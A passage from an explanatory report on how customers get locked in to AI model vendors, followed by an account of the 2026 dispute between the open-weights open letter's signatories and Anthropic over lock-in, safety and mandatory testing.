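The largest difference is between the first customer and the other three. The first customer keeps little from its fine-tuning except its letters, and it may also have to accept the vendor's next model at the vendor's price. GLM-5.2 and Olmo 3 differ little in practice until something goes wrong upstream, so in most years an insurer choosing between them would do better to compare how well they answer letters.

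The comparison also leaves out model quality. A closed model that answers letters much better could justify depending on its vendor, particularly for a company that keeps its training letters and tests in good order and could leave within a few months.

### The 2026 dispute among American companies

Lock-in became a political argument in July 2026. Moonshot released Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the release set off an industry campaign in defence of open weights. A senior White House official accused Moonshot of training K3 by distilling Anthropic's models, and the Treasury Secretary raised the possibility of sanctions against Chinese laboratories.

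On 24 July a group of companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), which Microsoft organised, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Nvidia, Meta, Amazon and Mistral signed it, as did Google and OpenAI, which sell closed models. By 3 August it had more than 270 signatories. Anthropic was the only leading laboratory that declined to sign.

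The signatories argue that open weights let customers control their data, adapt models and run them wherever they need to, so they don't depend on one provider or lose the skills they have built up. They say that competition among model developers also spreads to chips, clouds and applications. They accept that nobody can control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but think defenders against cyberattacks need models as good as the attackers'. They also point out that vendors of closed models can suffer breaches, and that having only a few such vendors creates single points of failure.

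In a statement published by Anthropic on 27 July, Amodei replied that the company had never asked for a ban. Amodei agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access and give customers more control, and that they strengthen competition "at least for some use cases". Amodei disagreed with them about safety, doubting that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, a capable model might help somebody make a dangerous virus quickly, while a vaccine takes years to produce and distribute. Amodei proposed keeping advanced chips from China, acting against large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

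Both sides have money at stake. The signatories include companies that host open models, such as Together AI and Fireworks AI, and chip makers such as Nvidia and AMD, which gain when customers can run good models anywhere. Anthropic gains when customers have fewer free alternatives, although Amodei opposed a ban on Chinese models that would have protected the company from competition. Google's and OpenAI's signatures are harder to explain by short-term interest.

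The two sides hardly differ on lock-in, and the evidence on hosts and prices supports their shared view. Neither said much about adapters, prompts or testing, which made up nearly all the cost of the insurer's move. The signatories claim that customers can keep what they build. This is true of a company that saves its training examples and the base model, but much less true of one that saves only its adapters.

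Mandatory testing could prevent customers of open models from getting the next version, because a developer couldn't publish a model that failed. Copies of earlier models would stay in use. Amodei spoke favourably of proposals that exempt less capable models. Under such a rule, an insurer that needs a 32-billion-weight model to answer claims letters would probably notice no change, but a company that wants the largest open models might get them later or not at all.
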